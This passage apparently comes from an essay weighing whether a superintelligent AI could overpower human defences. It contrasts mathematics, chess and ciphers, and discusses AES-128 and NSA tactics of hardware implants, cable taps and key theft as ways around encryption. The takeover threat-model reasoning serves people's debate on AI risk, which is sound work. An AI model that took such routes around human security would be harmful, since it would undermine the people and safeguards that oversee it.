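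Mathematics lacks the most important feature of chess here, an opponent who can hold a draw. A theorem may be too hard for a mathematician or an AI to prove, but it doesn't get harder as the solver improves. *AI is not normal technology* reports that an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry in 2026. A person who could match the best earlier mathematicians on every solved problem would not have earned the equivalent of a careful chess player's draw against that model. Greater intelligence can't solve a problem again once someone has solved it, but there are always other problems, and people can build on the result.

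Ciphers are more like chess, in that the weaker side may have a defence that doesn't depend on matching its opponent's intelligence. GoteNoSente suggests that even a superintelligence with a million years to prepare might only modestly improve on today's attacks against the full AES-128 cipher. If so, a person using the cipher correctly would be as safe from a superintelligence as a perfect noughts-and-crosses player. Nobody has proved that AES-128 is this secure.

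But an attacker can read a message without solving the mathematical problem that makes the cipher safe. *Complexity no Bar to AI* describes how the US National Security Agency (NSA) has intercepted computers in the post to add hidden hardware, tapped private cables and stolen keys. GoteNoSente replies that the NSA has long been good at hacking and still could not take over the world, even with the support of the US military.
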